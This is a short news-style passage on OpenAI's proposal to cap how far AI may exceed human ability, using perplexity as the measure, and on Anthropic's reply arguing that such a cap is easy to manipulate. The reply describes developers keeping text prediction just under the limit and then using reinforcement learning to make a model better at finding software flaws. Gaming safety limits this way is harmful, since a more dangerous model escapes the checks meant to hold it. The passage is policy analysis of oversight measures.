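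On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it had to choose between four equally likely options.

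Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it measures the finished model. If better algorithms let a developer reach the agreed level with a sixth of the chips, the model still counts as having reached it. But inspectors would have to test the model, which is harder than counting chips if the developer keeps the model secret.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's own figures and offered to work with others on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expected a perplexity limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A developer could stop improving a model's text prediction just short of the limit, then use reinforcement learning to make it much better at finding software flaws, and so more dangerous to banks, without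 breaking the agreement. If only American companies signed, Chinese developers could keep releasing open-weight models without any limit.
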